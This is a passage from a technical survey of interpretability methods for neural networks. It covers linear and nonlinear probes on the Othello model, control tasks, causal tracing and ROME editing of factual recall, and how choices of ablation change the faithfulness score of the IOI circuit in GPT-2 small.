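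The measured accuracy of 75.0% matches this limit only by coincidence, because it includes empty squares, which are easy to read linearly. Ordinary training wouldn't reach the limit on colour, because with four equally likely cases the usual training loss is lowest when p, q and r are all zero, which leaves the probe guessing. If about half the squares are empty, a probe that recognises all of them and guesses the colour of every disc will score about 75%.

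One of Nanda's experiments supports this account. When t is fixed, the colour depends on m alone, and a linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on the other positions once he flipped its answers. He speculated that the nonlinear probe had learned to compute the exclusive-or itself.

The first study was therefore right that the network tracks the board, but its conclusion about how the network represents it depended on the labels. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are natural labels for someone watching the game, but the network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules. Later work such as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) uses the relative labels from the start.

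### How much of the work the probe does

If the nonlinear probe did compute an exclusive-or, it performed part of the computation that a reader might credit to the network. Nanda notes that, in the extreme case, a powerful enough probe could extract the list of moves and compute the board from it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes on ELMo, an older language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 options. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its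 accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real task, but far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular form of regularisation, but it slightly lowered the large MLP's selectivity, to 4.1.

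Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which would help a probe whether or not that layer represents grammar better.

Low selectivity shows that a probe can memorise, but not that it did so on the real task. Critics have also questioned the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task is unlike language and rewards pure memorisation, because it gives each word only one label, while an English word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The prompt-based method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in that study,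 although the other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the network's activations cannot help a probe predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, and reports that this requires less tuning of the probe.

The Othello researchers relied on the untrained network instead. On that network, their nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one, which is good evidence that it couldn't compute the board from the moves alone. But this comparison can't detect a probe that does only the last step, converting a mine-and-yours representation into colours, because an untrained network has no such representation to convert.

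Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperform this control.

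### What interventions add

The board edits are stronger evidence than control tasks or untrained networks, neither of which can show that the network uses what a probe finds. After an edit, the network's moves were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This would be hard to explain if the network did not use the information.

However, the original edits didn't show whether the representation was linear or nonlinear. Nanda had regarded their success as moderate evidence that it was nonlinear, but edits based on a linear probe later worked just as well. An intervention can show that a probe has found something the network uses without showing that the probe describes it in the simplest way.

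The results also depend on where researchers intervene. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that in deeper Othello networks the board was generally easier to read in later layers, but editing it affected the next move only at certain layers. So the network may not use the information at the layer where probes read it most accurately.

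The network also has ways to find legal moves other than using the board. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. Editing the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues therefore suggest that several circuits operate together.

Researchers can also delete a probe's directions from the activations, then train a new probe to check whether the information is still present elsewhere. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe read the board with 99.4% accuracy. After the deletion, a new linear probe reached only 33%, which is chance for three labels. This rules out a second linear copy of the board at that layer, but not a nonlinear one.

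### Changing the data, the layer and the regularisation

Othello is unusual because a program can compute the true board for any game. Probes for properties such as truth depend more on the examples researchers collect. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this with linear probes that separate correct from incorrect answers to medical exam questions. They took 500 questions and had a language model rewrite each one in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's wording, clinical shorthand and internet slang. They trained probes on the textbook versions in four language models and measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is chance).

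The average AUROC on new textbook questions was 0.775. It fell by an average of 0.095 in the other three registers, with the largest drop, 0.144, in clinical shorthand. It fell by only 0.031 on medical specialties absent from the training data, but by 0.12 on MMLU-medical and 0.21 on MedMCQA, two other collections of exam questions. Rewriting MedMCQA questions in the style of the training questions didn't help, so Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop there comes from the way MedMCQA's wrong answers were written.

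The size of the register effect depended on how the researchers chose the layer. The drop was 0.095 with the best layer for each register, judged on the test questions themselves. It was 0.080 with the single layer that did best on average across registers, and 0.160 with the layer that did best on textbook questions alone. The last figure is the most relevant for someone who has only textbook examples, and the fairest to compare with the results on other exams, because the researchers chose the layer for those tests on textbook questions too. On that comparison, changing the register caused a larger drop than moving to MMLU-medical but a smaller one than moving to MedMCQA.

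Some of the loss came from the training data. Probes trained on an equal mix of all four registers regained an average of 0.061 on the three non-textbook ones and lost at most 0.033 on textbook questions. Regularisation may also have contributed. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers without regularisation, scored 0.070 higher on clinical shorthand. Mishra and colleagues argue that penalising large weights tied the regularised probe too closely to textbook prose. But the two probes differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect.

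Regularisation strength made little difference in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which probed a model that makes predictions from tables of data. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 8 and 9, and the increase stayed between 0.291 and 0.321 when the researchers varied the regularisation penalty by a factor of 10,000 across 45 datasets.

A probe's score can also fall because new data contain less information, even if the network handles them equally well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best prediction possible from the full input. He trained transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, a task that requires estimating how much the studies' true effects vary. On a new kind of data, a probe's R², the share of variation it explains,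 fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the available range that the probe recovered hardly changed:

original data: (0.64 − 0.01) / (0.82 − 0.01) = 78%

new data: (0.40 − 0.09) / (0.47 − 0.09) = 82%

Garg could compute the floor and ceiling exactly because he generated the data. For real language models, researchers have to estimate them, and a poor estimate would distort the result. When he applied a floor based on the input text to four influential probing studies, including the Othello work, some of their claims held up, but the input text largely explained the results behind others.

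Another problem is that probe scores near 100% leave little room to show further change. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of the language model OLMo-2 1B. One probe distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones that differed by a single word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted". Its accuracy reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat.

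The training step at which a property seemed to emerge also depended on the examples. Average accuracy passed 70% at step 1,000 for examples that differed by a single word, and at step 5,000 for sentences whose moral meaning depended on context, such as lying to protect someone or to humiliate them. Individual words were much more predictive in the first set, where a classifier that ignored word order reached 86% accuracy, compared with 63% in the second. The later step may therefore reflect a harder dataset as well as a later stage of learning.

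To detect changes after accuracy levels off, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded how much it took to make the probe fail. The result depended on whether he first rescaled the activations to a common size. Before rescaling, the amount of noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which looked like a large change in the representation. After he rescaled them, it changed little, from 13.8 to 15.0. Rescaling matters because the same amount of noise has more effect on small activations, and activation size varied between layers and over training.

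## Tracing where a language model recalls a fact

Researchers also use interventions to find where a language model recalls a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching they called causal tracing. They concluded that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts in the MLPs of its middle layers. When later researchers changed how they corrupted the input, which metric they used or how many layers they patched at once, the middle layers sometimes stood out much less.

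### Adding noise and restoring activations

The model should complete the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Causal tracing takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researchers store every activation and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add Gaussian noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors with which the tokens of "The Space Needle" enter the model. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so the model can hardly tell what the sentence is about.
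3. In the restored run, they leave the noise in place but put back the stored activation at one layer and one token.

The score for that place is the probability it recovers:

score = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues averaged these scores over 1,000 facts that the model recalled correctly, with ten random draws of noise for each. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, regained 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss. Restoring late layers at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position.

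The researchers then restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLPs regained up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention regained only 1.6. They also restored the residual stream while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did, which suggests that the MLPs in between are essential. Holding attention at its corrupted values made no such difference.

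Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They saw a similar pattern in models with up to 20 billion parameters. The pattern is an average, and some facts depart from it, such as one about "Windows Media Player", where the decisive token was "Windows".

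The pattern also appeared with other noise distributions and with noise on an extra token. But all of these checks used noise as the corruption and probability as the metric.

### Changing the corruption, the metric and the window

Zhang and Nanda also varied those choices in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They could then corrupt a prompt by swapping in the other subject, which leaves an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

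Researchers restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when they had corrupted the subject with noise, but that peak hardly stood out when they had swapped in a different subject. Across window sizes and metrics, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

The two corruptions remove different information, which may explain some of this gap. Swapping one landmark for another keeps the information that the subject is a landmark, but strong noise removes it. A layer that retrieves only general facts about landmarks could therefore matter under noise but not under a swap.

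The metric changed which token looked most important. Zhang and Nanda added up the MLP effects over all layers, then divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise and measured probability, a combination that ranks the last token above the middle tokens. Measuring logit difference instead reverses that order. Swapping the subject favoured the last token more than noise did, even though it flattened the peak across layers. Evidence about which token matters most therefore doesn't necessarily show which layer matters most.

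The third choice was how many adjacent layers to patch at once. A window of five layers gives one score for all five, so a high score doesn't mean that the middle layer is important by itself. Zhang and Nanda also patched the MLPs one at a time and added up the separate effects over the same layers. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak from joint patching was 1.40 times as high as this sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15. The layers may have an effect together that none has alone, or patching a window may keep corrupted information from entering between the patched layers.

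Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems. Swapping the numbers produced effects up to four times as concentrated as noise did for addition and subtraction, but the effects of the two corruptions were nearly equally concentrated for multiplication.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever possible, because noise can put the model into states it never encountered in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, where GPT-2 small must choose between two names. Some of its attention heads normally give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58, but with noise their average weights on the two names are 0.26 and 0.21. After a swap, restoring the heads that steer their attention brought the logit difference back to its full clean value, but with noise it recovered only about half. This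 is reasonable evidence that noise disrupts more than the information it targets. It doesn't show that the factual recall peak is an artefact, and they don't claim that it is. They keep noise as a fallback for subjects that have no replacement of the same length.

The researchers recommend logit difference as the metric, partly because it ignores components that raise both candidate answers equally. Probability can also hide components that work against the correct answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the names task, the correct name had a probability of about 3% after swapping, so a head that works against it could lower that probability by at most 3 percentage points. The researchers missed one of two such heads when they used probability, but detected both with logit difference.

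They also advise patching single layers first, and patching a window of layers together only when the single-layer effects are small. When a prompt has several key tokens, they suggest corrupting different ones, since each choice traces different information.

Methods have varied since then. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, introduces patching with an example that swaps the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the original noise but measures its effects with logit difference. It studies models that send each token through only some of their MLP blocks, and selects layers on one set of facts before testing them on another.

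### Restoring one part or corrupting it

These experiments all restore clean activations in a corrupted run. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda showed with two components, A and B, that feed into a third. The third component acts as an OR gate if either input is enough to produce its clean output, and as an AND gate if it needs both. In the table, 1 means a clean value and 0 a corrupted one, and the last two columns give the third component's output.

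| Experiment | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run, A corrupted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run, A restored | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Corrupting A has an effect only with the AND gate, and restoring A only with the OR gate.

Causal tracing can overlook components that work only in combination. If several MLPs must each add part of a fact, restoring one has little effect, but restoring the whole group brings the answer back. This may be why Meng and colleagues needed to restore windows of ten layers.

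A component can also have a strong restoration effect because it combines the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron repairs the answer because its stored value already reflects the head's output, but restoring only the head fails because "Peace" is still corrupted. Corrupting each part in a clean run shows that the answer depends on the head, the neuron and both words.

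Likewise, the peak at layer 15 shows that the residual stream there carries enough information to recover much of the answer, but the model may have assembled that information over many earlier layers.

### From tracing to editing

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change what the model recalls. Meng and colleagues tested this with an editing method called ROME. They treated an MLP's second weight matrix W as a memory in which a key vector k, representing the subject, retrieves a value vector Wk. To teach the model that the Space Needle is in Paris, they searched for a value v that makes it answer "Paris", then changed the matrix to

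W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100.0% of test cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Edits to the middle layers generalised best, which the researchers took as support for their account.

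That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing an individual fact reveals the best layer for editing it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, traced each one, and used ROME to edit each at nine different layers. Their measure of success was how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

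rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in this model, facts with a larger tracing effect had slightly lower rewrite scores, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%. For many facts, tracing identified layers outside the range normally edited, yet editing within that range still worked.

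ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little when they used other editing methods, whose success varied more, or other measures of success. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Tracing did help with the last task, which closely resembles causal tracing, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

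Meng and colleagues could reply that they had expected edits to work at several layers, since they had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. Successful edits well outside the middle layers are harder to reconcile with their account. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact even though only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. On their view, tracing shows where activations carry a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. Tracing may still correctly locate the activations that carry a fact, and it did help identify the subject's last token as a good place to edit.

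This also makes a successful edit weaker evidence of where a fact is stored. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthful answering in a model with 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit to 16 heads chosen with probes worked much better than the same edit to 16 random heads. But when the researchers optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well. For five of 24 heads drawn at random, an optimised edit to that head alone matched training across the heads in all layers. Truthfulness may differ from factual recall, but the experiment shows that an edit must be compared with the best possible edits elsewhere before it counts as evidence of location.

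Localisation can help with editing, provided that it targets the layers that retrieve the fact and that the test goes beyond the prompt used for the edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They confirmed that choosing components by their effect on the output, as causal tracing does, often worked no better than updating the whole model. They then looked for the layers that retrieve the fact, which for athletes and their sports were the MLP layers over which a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose sharply. Edits confined to these layers held up better when the researchers asked for the fact as a multiple-choice question, and when they retrained the model on half of the original facts and checked whether the other half returned.

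### Factual recall in newer models

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with the original noise and with probability as the metric. In the GPT and LLaMA families, early MLP layers again had large restoration effects at the subject's last token. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers had large effects too.

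The researchers then tried to confirm this by blocking one module, either attention or an MLP. They restored the state at the subject's last token but kept that module at its corrupted value. For each type of module, they chose the layer where the restoration effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the effect disappeared.

| Model | MLP blocked | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|
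| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (1B) | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek model built on Qwen (1.5B) | 84% | 0% |

On this test, MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models, including the two where restoration had pointed to attention. Choe and colleagues argue that information can travel around a single blocked attention layer, which would make attention behave like one input to an OR gate. They therefore zeroed the outputs of five consecutive layers, and blocking early attention in Qwen then did substantial damage.

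They conclude that early attention contributes more than the MLPs to recall in Qwen. A safer conclusion from the table is that both contribute, because blocking one MLP layer removed more than 80% of the effect. Zeroing five layers is also drastic, and some of the damage may come from putting the model in states it never normally reaches.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for a set of layers sufficient to recall a fact rather than for a peak. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the subject's state, copying it into all later layers, and still get "German". Then they tested which earlier layers the subject could skip. They fed its starting vector into the highest layer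 that still led to the right answer, then repeated the jump from that layer's output. They filled the skipped layers with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so those layers could not supply the answer.

For most facts, several layers had to process the subject, often with gaps between them, and the last of these layers was in the early-to-middle part of the model. Meng and colleagues identified the same general region, but as a single continuous block. When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found at least one other sufficient set of layers for most facts, usually longer and deeper. They suggest that an edit succeeds when it changes a step that recall requires, even if the fact isn't stored there. Their search always takes the longest jump that works, so it may miss other sufficient sets.

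## Retesting the indirect object identification circuit

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model has to complete a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, "Mary". Zhang and Nanda used this task to compare noise with swapped words. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small performs it and found what is now the most studied circuit in any language model. They reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. Other researchers repeated the test with small changes and got scores from below 0% to above 100%.

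### A circuit for choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

A simple procedure solves the task: list the names in the sentence, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The circuit carries out these steps with 26 attention heads:

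- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Induction heads do the same with the help of previous token heads.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit.
- Negative name mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.
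- Backup name mover heads mostly take over when the ordinary name movers stop working. When the researchers ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

To test the circuit, the researchers ablated all the heads outside it and left the MLPs alone. They replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over "ABC" prompts, which use three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These prompts have no right answer, so the mean carries no information about which name to choose. The researchers computed a separate mean for each template and token position to preserve the grammar. The circuit's average logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, which gives the figure of 87%.

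A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1, although it left out heads that the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness. They ablated the same heads in the circuit and in the full model and checked whether both lost the same amount. The results agreed for random sets of heads and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

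The completeness test also has problems. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed incomplete circuits that become complete by this definition when an analyst removes components.

The backup heads are also hard to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well such a search separates backup heads from other heads, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The search scored 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation. A method that accounts for what happens when other heads are ablated too scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four replacement values tested.

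### Six choices in an ablation test

Miller and colleagues describe any ablation test of a circuit in terms of six choices. The last column shows the choices Wang and colleagues made when they measured faithfulness.

| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | Heads |
| Component type | Nodes, edges, whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
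| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, value from another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions, or specific ones | Specific |
| Direction | Remove clean activations, or restore them | Remove |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside |

Replacing an activation with its value from another prompt is called resample ablation. Ablating a node, unlike ablating an edge, affects every later component that reads from it.

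The last two choices together give four tests. In a clean run, the behaviour should survive if the analyst ablates everything outside the circuit and disappear if the analyst ablates the circuit instead. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's clean activations should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not.

The first and third tests both measure whether the circuit is sufficient, but they aren't equivalent. When the analyst restores a circuit's nodes in a corrupted run, the clean signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. Ablating all of those edges in a clean run prevents this.

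### How the score changed

Miller and colleagues kept the original measure of faithfulness:

logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100%

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0% means that it favours the wrong name. They then kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

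| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample ablation instead of mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| All token positions instead of specific ones | Lower |
| "John and Mary … John" instead of "Mary and John … John" | Higher |
| More ABC prompts behind the mean | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and specific token positions, so a test that ablates edges at specific positions represents their hypothesis best. The median score on that test was well over 100%. An analyst who saw this score would have had less confidence in the circuit than one who saw 87%, and might have added or removed edges.

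The score rose steadily with the size of the dataset used to compute the mean. The original test used about seven ABC prompts per template. One likely reason for the increase is that a mean over so few prompts still contains information about the particular names in them, which interferes with the circuit.

Variengien, who helped find the circuit, found similar differences when he tested it with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that resamples activations along separate paths through the model. He attributed the gap between those results and the 87% to two of the same choices, because resampling did more damage than mean ablation in this case and selecting paths is stricter than selecting nodes.

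Resampling can also add misleading information. Miller and colleagues saw this in a circuit that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model with means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. With resample ablation it scored 0%, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and carried information about that sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. This doesn't refute the researchers who found the circuit, since they were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a complete circuit.

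### Two ways to average

An analyst with many prompts can compute the percentage in two ways. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided. Miller and colleagues also tried dividing for each prompt and then averaging the percentages, which gave substantially higher scores. An invented example with two prompts shows how this can happen:

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Recovered |
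|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.25 | 187.5% |

The ratio of the means is 2.25 ÷ 2.25, or 100%, while the mean of the ratios is 187.5%. The second prompt dominates the mean of the ratios because the model's own difference is small on that prompt, so an error of one logit counts as 200%, compared with 25% on the first prompt.

The ratio of means can also mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. Here the circuit is one logit too low on one prompt and one logit too high on the other, so it scores 100% without matching the model on either. Reporting the average size of the error as well, which here is 1 logit or 44% of the model's average difference, would reveal the mismatch.

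The circuit's scores varied widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and that a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and that researchers should report the worst case along with the average.

### When the ablation decides which circuit is correct

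Miller and colleagues tested whether a single ablation method is right and the others are mistaken, using models whose workings they already knew. They used Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program directly into the weights of a small transformer, without training. One such model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". Given the sequence y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

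The model has two layers, but the program uses only the MLP in the first layer and the attention head in the second. An edge runs directly from the input to that head. The head uses only the positional information from this edge, which is the same in every prompt.

Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement value:

- With resample ablation, the replacement comes from another sequence, which has the same positions. The head receives the same positional information as before, the output doesn't change, and the edge is unnecessary.
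- With zero ablation, the positional information disappears and the model fails, so the edge is necessary.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three methods of finding circuits automatically. They treated the circuit required under zero ablation as the correct answer, but the methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. None of the three fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to score edges instead of nodes, and compared all three with the circuit required under resample ablation. All three recovered this circuit perfectly, so at least part of the earlier failure came from using the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer.

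Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't by itself define a best circuit, because "the ablation partly determines the task." The edge belongs in the circuit only if working out token positions is part of the task. Likewise, in GPT-2 small, an analyst should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit is meant to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it is meant to include only the part that chooses between the names.

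Even "mean ablation" is an incomplete description without the dataset used to compute the mean. A reader of a forum post about the paper pointed out that a mean over ordinary web text would remove the same general information as zero ablation. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

This argument explains some of the differences better than others. Zero and mean ablation remove different information, so they can reasonably give different circuits. But increasing the number of prompts used to compute the mean isn't intended to change the task, and it still changed the score. That difference looks more like measurement error. Researchers have since analysed IOI under 15,840 specifications to see how such choices combine.

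### Are the extreme scores real failures?

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the variation between prompts is largely harmless. Their measure of faithfulness differs slightly from the original because they first subtract the result on the corrupted prompt. It therefore compares how much the circuit's output changes with how much the model's output changes when the clean prompt replaces the corrupted one.

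Their main example is subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so a poor score couldn't result from averaging across prompts. Some scores were still extreme. On one prompt, a circuit of 31 edges was 27% away from the model's behaviour, but some larger circuits were about 8,000% away.

The worst scores usually came from prompts where the model's own output hardly moved, so the researchers were dividing by a number close to zero. When they measured the gap without dividing, those prompts tended to have smaller gaps than the others. They found broadly the same trends for IOI and for a second small model, Pythia-160M.

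Wu and colleagues also explain why a circuit of fixed size does worse on these prompts. As the model's response weakens, the contributions of the most important edges shrink a lot, while those of the minor edges change little. The minor edges, which the circuit leaves out, then make up a larger share of the total. The researchers recommend the ratio of means, which gives less weight to prompts with a weak response. It also matches how most methods find circuits, since they add up each edge's scores over all prompts before selecting edges.

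Near-zero denominators convincingly explain scores in the tens of thousands of percent. It is less clear that they explain the wide spread among the middle half of the IOI prompts, which a few extreme scores can't produce. Using the ratio of means also doesn't prevent errors from cancelling.

### Optimal ablation

Another response is to choose a replacement value that does the least unnecessary damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the model needs, from spoofing, which inserts information that misleads it, as when a replacement activation points to another athlete's sport. Only the damage from deletion shows how important the component was.

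Their method, optimal ablation, replaces a component's activation with whichever constant keeps the model closest to its normal output on the task:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M_a(x), M(x))

Here M(x) is the full model's output on prompt x, and M_a(x) is its output when the component is fixed at the value a. The researchers start with a at the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

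Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing. Of all replacements that carry no such information, the true optimum does the least damage. Zero and the mean are also constants, so they can't do better. Resampling at random gives an average of the losses from many fixed values, and an average can't be lower than the lowest of them. Any damage these methods do beyond the optimum's must therefore be spoofing.

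On IOI, for the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling from a random prompt, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. It did 88.9% as much as resampling from a matched prompt that differed only in the names, so using a matched prompt already avoids most of the spoofing for single components.

The differences were also large for whole circuits. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits under each method and measured their KL divergence from the full model. With 1,000 edges, the divergence under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under matched resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under random resampling. The circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand also compared much better with automatically found circuits under optimal ablation. The best circuit of the same size had a divergence only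 29% lower than the manual circuit's, whereas under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges had a divergence 84–85% lower.

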